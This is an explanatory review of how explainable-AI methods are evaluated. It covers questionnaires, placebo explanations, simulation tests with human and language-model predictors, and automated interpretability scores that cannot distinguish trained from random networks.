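That number is easy to misread as a percentage. The lowest possible score is 0.2, because strongly disagreeing with a statement still earns one point, and a doctor who answered "neutral" to everything would score 0.6. The total also mixes understanding with convenience, so an explanation can lose as many points for being slow as for being confusing. Holzinger and colleagues warn that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not be the same size as the other steps, which makes adding up the answers questionable. They presented the scale with this one example and described an evaluation study as still in progress.

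### Rating the inputs

A clearly worded explanation can still mean nothing to the person reading it. If a bank tells an applicant that their "character" was too low, the applicant needs to know what "character" measures. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a questionnaire about a model's inputs, or features. People can fill it in before the model is trained.

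Its development was much more thorough. The researchers drew statements from earlier work, revised them with six experts and five laypeople, and asked 89 others whether the wording was clear. That left 28 statements. Then 1,440 people each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring.

The researchers chose the final statements using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of statements people tend to answer alike. Each group is assumed to reflect one underlying attitude, called a factor. The researchers used half of the participants to find the groups and the other half to check that the same groups appeared.

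They found two factors. The first is whether people know what the feature means and how it is measured ("I know what this feature measures"). The second is whether they think it belongs in the prediction ("I think that the feature is important for the outcome"). The final version has eight statements for numerical features, such as cholesterol, and nine for categorical features, such as tumor stage. For numerical features, the correlation between the factors was only 0.48 in the second half of the sample, so people often knew what a feature was without thinking it belonged in the prediction, or the reverse.

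One good reason to report the two averages separately is that the second factor includes the statement "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome." An applicant might understand why a bank uses postcodes and still object to it, and that objection would lower a combined score as if it were poor understanding. The statement is an odd one to keep, because Rossberg and colleagues had earlier rejected a focus group's suggestion to measure fairness on the grounds that fairness was not about understanding.

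Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, then used the scale to choose a model's input features. They worked with two datasets, one on phone customers who might switch companies and one on whether patients smoked. About 30 people rated each feature. For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative. For smoking, choosing by understandability replaced two blood measurements with age and weight.

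The two models' accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of each other on both datasets, using a measure that gives equal weight to both outcomes. The second model used only the familiar features, so there were no unfamiliar ones to hide in its explanations. The comparison does not show how much accuracy is lost by using only five features. On the smoking data, a model with all 24 features averaged 83.1%, compared with about 75.5% for both small models.

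The measured benefit to readers depended on how the researchers asked. When 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, explanations with understandable features scored 1.03 points higher on the phone customer data and 0.08 points higher on the smoking data. Neither difference was statistically significant. When another 60 people saw the explanations side by side and picked the one they understood better, they chose the understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for the phone customer data and 71.5% for the smoking data. Side-by-side choices are probably more sensitive because each person compares the explanations directly. Both methods record what people believe they understood, and Rossberg and colleagues suggest that future research measure comprehension objectively.

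### Placebo explanations

People can feel that they understand a system when they do not. Researchers can test whether ratings reveal this by giving some people a placebo explanation, which has the form of a reason but no useful content. For the X-ray tool, it might be "The system flagged pneumonia because the image shows signs consistent with pneumonia."

The idea of a placebo explanation goes back to a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people often accept an empty reason for a request when the inconvenience is small. Studies of AI have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which placebo explanations raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did. In another experiment from the same year, people who saw meaningful heatmaps differed in confidence from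 people who saw meaningless ones, so people sometimes notice when an explanation is empty.

For their own experiment, Shymanski and colleagues recruited 189 Americans and divided them into three equal groups. Participants had to choose the ages at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. The researchers took the correct answers from a calculator. In the practice round of ten scenarios, everyone saw the correct ages after answering, and two of the groups also got an explanation from an "AI agent".

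For someone who should wait until 70, the placebo explanation was that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The "actionable" explanation was that this person would live a long time and so should file later to get larger monthly payments. Participants could apply the actionable explanation to new cases. They took a test of ten new scenarios without help and earned a bonus for accuracy. Afterward, they filled in a questionnaire with a seven-point scale.

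| Group | Average error on the test, in years |
|---|---|
| Actionable explanations | 2.52 |
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Placebo explanations | 3.05 |

The actionable group did significantly better than the placebo group. It also did better than the group with no explanations, but that difference was statistically significant only for the bonuses people earned, not for the size of their errors.

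The two groups that had an agent were almost equally satisfied with it, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than half a point. A hospital that relied on this rating would not have detected any problem with the placebo.

The abstract's description of the two kinds of explanation as "equally satisfying" is too strong. Only one of the three statements about the agent was about its explanations, and the other two were about enjoying it. People also rated separate statements about whether the explanations had helped them understand. These ratings were somewhat higher for actionable explanations, but the experiment could not establish either that the groups differed or that they were the same. Placebos did not make people more satisfied with the practice round than no explanation did.

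The wording of the statements also affected how well ratings tracked test results. Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with error (−0.07), while people who said the explanations had helped them understand tended to make smaller errors (−0.32). This seems to favor asking about understanding directly, though some participants may have been reporting how well they had just done, since they saw their errors and bonuses during the test, before they filled in the questionnaire.

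### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to believe they understand how things work in more depth than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. People who are confident they know how a zipper works often become less confident once they have to explain it step by step.

Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI in 2021. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary of the study, people who saw explanations of individual outputs overestimated how well they understood the system, and they lowered their ratings after taking a test. The score can therefore depend on whether people answer the questionnaire before or after a test, even if the explanations stay the same.

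Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Perceived System Predictability*. They developed a six-statement questionnaire to measure how well people feel they can predict a system, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." 200 people studied 20 examples from a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, predicted its output for new sentences, and filled in the questionnaire.

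The six answers were consistent with each other (alpha 0.87), but their average had almost no correlation with how many predictions people got right (0.05). When the researchers added random noise to the program, people predicted it less accurately but felt just as able to predict it. Heatmaps produced higher ratings than bar charts showing the same information but did not improve people's predictions.

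Schuff and colleagues also fitted a more flexible statistical model that accounted for trust and several other factors. In that model, people who felt more able to predict the program did moderately better, so the ratings may contain some information. People who trusted the program more did worse.

The researchers suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth could explain why people didn't notice the noise. Anyone can judge whether a restaurant review is positive, and participants may have mistaken that ability for knowledge of the program. In an earlier experiment with colored shapes and arbitrary labels, where people had no such knowledge to rely on, ratings varied with how predictable the system was. If this explanation is right, physicians reading X-rays may be especially prone to the illusion, because they have strong opinions about what the image shows. The experiments did not test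 the explanation directly, so it remains a hypothesis.

### What ratings are good for

A physician can answer eight rating questions in a couple of minutes, and nobody has to write test cases or work out the right answers. A developer can therefore collect ratings early and often.

Questionnaires are also good at finding confusing words. In the smoking dataset, people gave a comparatively low rating to a feature called "hearing (right)", even though it sounds simple. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that the unit of measurement was the problem. A developer who knew about this could fix it quickly.

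Schuff and colleagues add that even mistaken feelings affect what people do. They cite research on university teaching in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. A teacher who looked only at the students' ratings might go back to lecturing, but test results alone would not explain why the students were unhappy.

Satisfaction also matters for its own sake. A bank that refuses someone a loan owes them an explanation they can make sense of, and if it leaves them bewildered, it has treated them poorly, even if the explanation was accurate. But a placebo explanation might satisfy them just as well, so satisfaction can't be the only thing the bank owes them.

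Suppose 30 physicians give the X-ray tool's explanations an average rating of 4.5 out of 5. The hospital can conclude that these physicians felt they understood the explanations and were not put off by the wording. The rating doesn't show whether they know that the tool relies partly on the hospital's label in the corner of the image, or whether they would catch the tool's mistakes. Physicians also do not always notice how an explanation has affected them.

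The hospital should also be careful about comparing that 4.5 with another tool's 4.1 if different people did the rating, because the second tool may have had stricter raters. In the feature-selection study, consistent differences between raters accounted for 55% of the variation in scores on one dataset and 80% on the other, after allowing for the type of explanation. One study that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed found that people who are easily satisfied in general are also more satisfied with explanations.

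## Comprehension tests that ask people to predict the model

A researcher who wants to know whether physicians understand the X-ray tool can replace the rating scale with a simulation test, which has right and wrong answers.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. For example, a physician who has studied 20 of a diagnostic tool's past decisions might look at another X-ray and predict whether the tool will output "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

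In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output after a particular change to the input. In the invented example of the X-ray with the hospital label, the tool gives the whole image a 0.90 probability of pneumonia and flags anything above 0.50. Covering the hazy patch in the lung lowers the probability to 0.60, so the flag stays. Covering the label lowers it to 0.35, so the flag disappears. A physician who believes the tool relies on the lung will probably get both predictions wrong, so the test can reveal that mistaken belief.

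In these tests, the right answer is whatever the model did, even if the model was mistaken. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, therefore scores predictions of the model separately from identifications of the bird. Someone can recognize the bird and still fail to predict that the model will misidentify it.

### Why the score is a gain

People can often predict a model without knowing anything about it. If the X-ray tool is right 90% of the time, a radiologist who diagnoses every image correctly will also predict 90% of the tool's outputs. Researchers therefore compare people's accuracy with and without the explanation:

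gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Here are invented results for two tools.

| | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| Tool B | 55% | 75% | 20 points |

People predict tool A better, but they have learned almost nothing from its explanations. They also had little room to improve, since someone who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points. A researcher can leave more room by choosing test images that the tool gets wrong more often. If the tool is wrong on half of them, a radiologist who just diagnoses every image correctly scores 50%.

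An explanation can also give away the answer. Anyone who reads "the tool flagged this image because of haze in the right lung" can predict that the tool flagged the image. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) calls this leakage and checks for it by testing whether the explanation alone is enough to predict the output. Researchers can also avoid the problem by explaining one set of cases and testing people on a different set.

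### Hase and Bansal's experiments

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a forward test in which people would see an explanation of the same case they had to predict. Hase and Bansal (2020) objected in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that many explanations make the prediction trivial. LIME, for example, can display the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal designed a stricter test that later researchers have used as a template.

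They used two tasks. In one, a neural network classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative. In the other, a network predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each test used one task and one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gives weights for the most important words or facts.
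- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model very probably gives the same output.
- Prototype shows a similar known example and the features that make it similar.
- Decision Boundary lists a series of edits that would flip the output.
- Composite combines the other four.

The forward test had four steps.

1. The students studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
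2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, the students saw an input, the model's output for it, and an altered version of the input. They then predicted the model's output for the altered version, once without explanations and once with explanations of the original outputs.

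Hase and Bansal combined four controls. The explanations never described the cases that students had to predict, and the first round of predictions served as a baseline. The forward test had equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, and in the counterfactual test the alterations changed the output half the time. Students also had to answer every question. If they could skip some, an explanation that helped with only a few easy cases would look better than it was.

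Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7% of outputs for the reviews and 70.7% for income. The table shows the gains in percentage points, first by task and then by type of test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
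| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of these gains, LIME on income and Prototype in the counterfactual test, were statistically significant. Even these are weak evidence, because with 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance if none of the explanations worked. The estimates were also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's 11.3-point gain runs from about 2 to 20 points, and several methods that showed no clear benefit could still have a useful one.

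The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. Students gave Composite some of the highest ratings, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

Individual questions show how an explanation can help or fail. In one, the model labeled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny moment". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which suggested that the output would stay positive. The output did stay positive, and correct predictions by students using LIME or Prototype rose from three out of six to five out of six.

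Another review began "A bittersweet film". Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words flipped the model's output to negative. Anchor's rule for the original review was the single word "bittersweet", so it did not cover the altered version. With all the types of explanation combined, only seven of 13 predictions were correct.

Some of the difficulty had little to do with the explanations. Students could not look back at the 16 examples while making forward predictions, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. Everyone saw the explanations second, and no group repeated the test without them, so practice could account for part of any gain.

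### Learning to predict an image classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticized this fixed order and assigned different people to each condition. They recruited 1,150 online participants to test six kinds of heatmap. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. They saw heatmaps only while studying. They could look back at the examples during the test, so it depended less on memory.

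One control group saw heatmaps that marked visually striking areas and had no connection to the classifier. This tested whether any colorful overlay would help, perhaps by making people pay more attention.

The images came in three sets. The first showed huskies and wolves, and the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second showed leaves from two plant families that lay people could not easily tell apart. The third showed two species of fox that a standard classifier often confused. In the first and third sets, half of the classifier's outputs were wrong.

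Here is the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests, for some of the groups.

| What people saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Simple gradients | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |

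Grad-CAM raised scores by about 21 points for the huskies and wolves, where a heatmap over the snow makes the shortcut easy to spot. SmoothGrad and simple gradients helped most with the leaves, raising scores by almost 10 points. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. The unrelated heatmaps didn't help much with anything, so the gains are unlikely to be explained by participants paying extra attention.

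Colin and colleagues divide accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them, instead of reporting the difference. Grad-CAM's overall ratio for huskies and wolves was 1.34. The same number of extra correct answers gives a larger ratio when the baseline is low, so readers need to see the baseline with either measure.

They suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the classifier used, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a heatmap marks a fox's ears, people still don't know whether the classifier responded to their shape, size or color. Heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions looked similar in the two classes, which supports this explanation, but a correlation across three sets of images is suggestive at best. The deletion score did not explain the failure. On the sets where heatmaps helped, methods with better deletion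 scores tended, if anything, to be less useful.

Later experiments also found that the benefit of an explanation depends on the task. In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted the outputs of models for wine quality or mushroom edibility. Explanations that used weights helped more with wine, where the inputs had a roughly linear effect, and decision trees helped more with mushrooms. People predicted significantly worse when they had to recall a decision tree than when they could read it. A physician who predicts a model well with the explanation on the screen may therefore do worse from memory an hour later.

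These tests can be cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one set of images at about $50, but their participants were lay people paid for a few minutes of work. Some researchers now have language models take the test instead, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes.

### When language models explain themselves

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether a language model's explanation of its answer helps people predict how it will answer related questions. The 28 volunteers were all students, and most used language models frequently.

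The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, the answer from GPT-4 (by then an old OpenAI model) and a follow-up question. They had to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, even if they thought it would be wrong, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They saw no explanation in the first phase and GPT-4's own explanation in the second. The study used 50 starting questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up. Language models wrote three kinds, and the researchers designed the other four to change something specific about the question.

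| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes an assumption ("If there were no king...") | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
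| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was two percentage points. Each phase had 100 predictions of each kind, so the gain was about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth report in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve" prediction for people as well as language models, but the gains among people are too small and uneven to support the claim about them.

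The kind of follow-up mattered much more than the explanation. Accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% across the kinds of follow-up, and explanations never changed it by more than six points. When the follow-up was nearly the same as the original question, people could predict the same answer. When it changed an assumption, they did worse than random guessing, probably because they still predicted the same answer. A researcher could therefore make explanations look more or less useful by choosing different questions.

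The volunteers' written comments suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned programs that provide school lunches, and a volunteer could apply that fact to a follow-up about students being guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were convincing but irrelevant. After reading one that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail leading to a wrong prediction.

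An explanation may also help people predict a model by teaching them about the subject. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a language model as the predictor. They found that a model's step-by-step reasoning also helped the predictor with other models' answers, though less than with that model's own. Some of the gain in such a test therefore comes from knowing more about the task, not the model.

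### Other questions with right answers

A comprehension test can ask about things other than the model's output. *Why not both?* (2023) used nine multiple-choice questions to cover five aspects of understanding, including which inputs matter to a model in general, which mattered in a particular case, what the model would output and when it would be wrong. People who had seen explanations did better at predicting the model than people who had seen only predictions. They also did better on which inputs matter in general, which was unsurprising because the explanations contained that information.

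For the X-ray tool, a test could ask the physician which part of the image contributed most to the flag. The correct answer in the invented example is the hospital label. To write such a question, the researcher has to know the answer, which is difficult with a real neural network. If the answer key comes from a heatmap, the question tests only whether people can read the heatmap.

A test can also ask people what would change the model's output. Rawshan and colleagues had participants change one attribute of a wine or mushroom to flip the output. In preliminary sessions, 24 students were told to change the attribute as little as possible, and the labels were "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that knowledge of wine or mushrooms would be less useful. In the main study, people did worse at flipping the output than at predicting it, because they had to reason backward from the output they wanted, which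 is harder than following a rule forward. The researcher can score an answer by running the model on the changed input, without knowing the model's true reasons.

A comprehension test may help patients most if it asks physicians to predict when the tool will fail. A physician could look at several X-rays and pick the ones that the tool will get wrong, or describe a type of patient it is likely to miss. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) separates understanding the task, understanding the model's decisions and understanding its errors, and argues that explanations cannot improve people's understanding of the errors unless they bring some intuition about the task. For example, a physician who knows that the tool will flag an image still needs some idea of whether the patient has pneumonia to tell that the flag is wrong.

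### Where prediction and understanding come apart

People can predict a model's outputs without knowing how it produces them. A hospital clerk might notice that an AI tool flags most X-rays taken at night, when the emergency department sends its sickest patients, and predict the tool's results fairly well without looking at an image.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this with 200 online participants. Each person saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether a certain stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch but did not reveal the class, and the rest of the line had peaks and valleys too. Participants practiced on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more. Afterward, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

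Among the 51 people with fully accurate heatmaps, average accuracy was 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The average is a little misleading because some people did very well and others did no better than chance. Twenty-three got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Of those 23, only 12 named peaks or valleys, nine named something else, and two named nothing.

Some of the 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. Others may have learned to associate a shape with a class without working out why. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes "knowing how" to do something from "knowing that" something is the case, and a simulation test mostly measures the first. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes a stronger objection, that reproducing a process does not necessarily mean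 understanding it. It cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook.

One reply is that prediction is a minimum requirement. If people can't predict even a simple model after studying accurate explanations, the explanations are unlikely to help them make better decisions. A better test can also include cases where the wrong reasons lead to wrong predictions. For example, someone who thinks the AI in Baer's experiment looks for a rising line should get questions about rising lines with a valley in the marked stretch, and the clerk should get X-rays taken at night of healthy patients.

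People can also know the reasons for a model's output and still predict it badly. A physician might know that a model adds up 200 weighted measurements but be unable to do the sum. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) had people work out the outputs of three types of model, with 930 attempts for each type. They were correct 77% of the time for decision trees, 64% for logistic regression (a weighted sum) and 60% for neural networks. When the input changed, accuracy stayed at 77% for decision trees but fell to 54% for neural networks. Low scores on such a test may reflect arithmetic mistakes as much as poor understanding.

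In Baer and colleagues' experiment, another group had heatmaps that were slightly off target. Of the 17 people in that group who named the right rule, nine got fewer than 16 predictions right. They may have known what to look for but looked in the wrong place, though some may have mentioned peaks without understanding the rule. Giving people a calculator or letting them consult the explanation can reduce such failures. Whether this help is fair depends on the use, because an engineer auditing the tool can run calculations, while an emergency physician has to manage without them.

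A high score may also come entirely from typical cases. Suppose 95 of 100 test X-rays are typical and the other five carry a label from a different hospital. Someone who predicts the tool correctly on every typical case and none of the unusual ones scores 95%, but doesn't know how it behaves where its reliance on the label is most dangerous. Similarly, in the apartment-pricing experiments, the people best at predicting the model were poor at correcting it on unusual apartments.

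The obvious remedy is to include many more unusual cases and report their score separately, because an average that included them would no longer estimate how well people predict the tool in daily work. The researcher also has to know which cases are unusual for the model, and these may not look unusual to a physician. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) allows for inputs where the explanation gives a person no basis for a prediction, and it scores how widely an explanation applies separately from whether people's predictions from it are right. An explanation that supports a few safe predictions would then not look as good as one that works for many kinds of input.

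Even people who predict a model well may not do as well when they use it for real work. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level. One kind of explanation showed similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. The 183 people asked to predict the AI's judgment were right 64% of the time with either kind.

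In a second experiment, other participants judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, people who saw similar meals were right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw lists of ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues think the difference did not appear in the prediction test because that test forces everyone to study the explanations, while people making a decision can ignore them and accept the advice.

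However, participants in the prediction test saw each meal's true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75%. Participants scored lower than that. No group made predictions without explanations, so we can't calculate how much either kind of explanation helped. The two kinds may have scored equally because the test was too crude to detect a difference.

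## Language models as stand-ins for human readers

Each new version of an explanation needs a new group of people to take the comprehension test, so many evaluators give the test to a language model instead. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate generated text such as explanations. The five who worked at large technology companies said they almost always defaulted to automated judges because they needed quick results and often couldn't collect human ratings.

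Describing all 1.5 million features that researchers have found inside GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would take one person about 60 years of full-time work at five minutes per feature. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that language models could do the work for $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model. Earlier automated methods would have cost about $200,000.

A stand-in for a human reader must succeed and fail on the same cases as people do. If a physician can't follow a rationale full of abbreviations but a language model can, the model's score will overstate how clear the rationale is. Matching people's average score is not enough. Physicians might predict the X-ray tool's output well on typical images and badly on images from another hospital, while a language model does the reverse. Both could score 80%, but the model's results would lead the developer to fix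 the wrong explanations.

### Predicting another model's answers

In the experiment where GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy by only two percentage points, Hong and Roth also tested two language models as judges, on a larger set of questions. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. An evaluator who had tested only the language models would have concluded that the explanations were very useful.

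Much of this difference may come from the scoring. People had to answer yes or no every time, but the judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, averaged over the seven kinds of follow-up question.

| | Questions attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
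| Weaker judge, no explanation | 52% | 84% | 44% |
| Weaker judge, with explanation | 85% | 86% | 74% |
| Stronger judge, no explanation | 64% | 84% | 54% |
| Stronger judge, with explanation | 81% | 86% | 70% |

When the judges answered, they were almost as accurate without the explanation as with it. The explanations mainly made them answer more often. That could still be a benefit, since the extra questions they answered may have been harder. But if the judges had flipped a coin instead of declining, the gains would have been about 13 and 7 points instead of 30 and 16. Requiring an answer to every question, as Hase and Bansal did, would have removed this ambiguity.

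The judges also made different predictions from people. On the questions that both answered, the weaker judge agreed with people about 60% of the time and the stronger judge about 57%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The gap was especially clear for follow-up questions that changed an assumption. People without explanations answered only 36% of these correctly. The weaker judge attempted only 41% of such questions in its larger set, but was right on 83% of those it attempted. A developer who relied on this judge might never discover that such questions confuse people.

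Language-model judges may be more useful for ranking explanations than for measuring how much they help. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth had GPT-5-mini predict how three small language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Giving it a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points. Naming the most influential sentence in the passage raised it by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word made almost no difference. Having a language model rewrite the attribution as a more fluent sentence added only about 2 points.

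Hong and Roth repeated part of the test with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor. Again, step-by-step reasoning helped most and naming a sentence was the most useful form of attribution, so the ranking was not specific to one model. However, two language models can share strengths that people lack, and no people took this version of the test.

Changing the judge can also turn a gain into a loss. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of unexpected behavior by language models, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and had an AI agent look for the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. Each experiment shows whether an edit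 changes the model's behavior, so it provides a test question with a known answer.

The researchers then trained two models to explain their own behavior, using written reports of these investigations as examples. Five language models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the results of new experiments with and without the explanations. The two models' explanations did not help the predictors before training, but afterward they helped the weakest predictors and made the strongest ones less accurate.

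Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. The strong predictors could already infer a lot from the conversation, so a bad explanation could reduce their accuracy more. Weak predictors probably benefited from any plausible cause an explanation pointed out.

The same explanation can therefore get a positive or a negative score depending on which model reads it. A developer could truthfully report that its explanations improve prediction after testing them only on a weak model. Choosing the strongest available model could also mislead, because the experiment did not include people and we don't know which of the five predictors a physician most resembles. Until someone makes that comparison, it would be better to report results for several predictors than for one.

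### Scoring descriptions of neurons and features

Researchers also use language models to describe the parts of a network. A neuron is a small unit in the network that produces a number, called its activation, for each word or piece of a word in a text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2023, introduced a four-step automated method for describing neurons and scoring the descriptions.

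1. Record the neuron's activations on many texts.
2. Show a language model some of these texts and activations, and have it write a description, such as "responds to dogs".
3. Give a language model only the description and some text, and have it predict the activation for each word.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the description's score.

Here is an example with invented activations.

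| | The | old | dog | slept | on | the | sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "responds to dogs" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "responds to furniture" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first description scores 0.97 and the second −0.23.

Predicting a number for every word takes a lot of computation, so researchers now mostly use simpler tasks. In "detection", a language model reads several passages and picks the ones that activate the neuron. *SAEBench*, a set of tests from 2025, uses a score of this type. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the fraction of passages the model classifies correctly. In "fuzzing", some words in the passages are highlighted, and the language model judges whether they are the ones that activate the neuron.

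Researchers have also largely moved from studying neurons to features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To find features, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the original model's activity from a large set of components, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each component represents a single concept.

#### Networks that have learned nothing

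A high score is supposed to mean that researchers have found something understandable in a network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks with nothing in them to understand. The researchers took Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made versions with random parameters, which can't write a sentence or answer a question. They trained autoencoders on the normal and random versions, then had another language model describe and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

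They also included a control in which they replaced each word with new random numbers every time it appeared. The control scored close to chance, as it should. But for the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the random versions overlapped with those of the trained model. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, so the test still worked to some extent for those models.

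A random network can have features that are easy to describe because a word normally enters the network as the same list of numbers each time. The network's random weights scramble that list but can leave different words distinguishable. An autoencoder may then find a feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday". A judge given the correct description, "responds to the word Tuesday", could predict almost perfectly when the feature is active.

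Heap and colleagues found evidence for this account. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety, as you would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The average score did not reflect this difference. The researchers leave open exactly how random networks produce such features.

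The score was arguably valid, because the descriptions of the random features were accurate. Heap and colleagues partly agree, noting that a random network still does something simple to its input, which an autoencoder might describe faithfully. They also don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks. They object to treating a high average score as evidence that researchers have found meaningful features. An average of 0.9 might mean that researchers understand how a model reasons about medicine, or that they have found thousands of features like the one for "Tuesday".

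Later work has mostly supported the warning. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports that a random version of GPT-2 can get high detection scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. This autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one.

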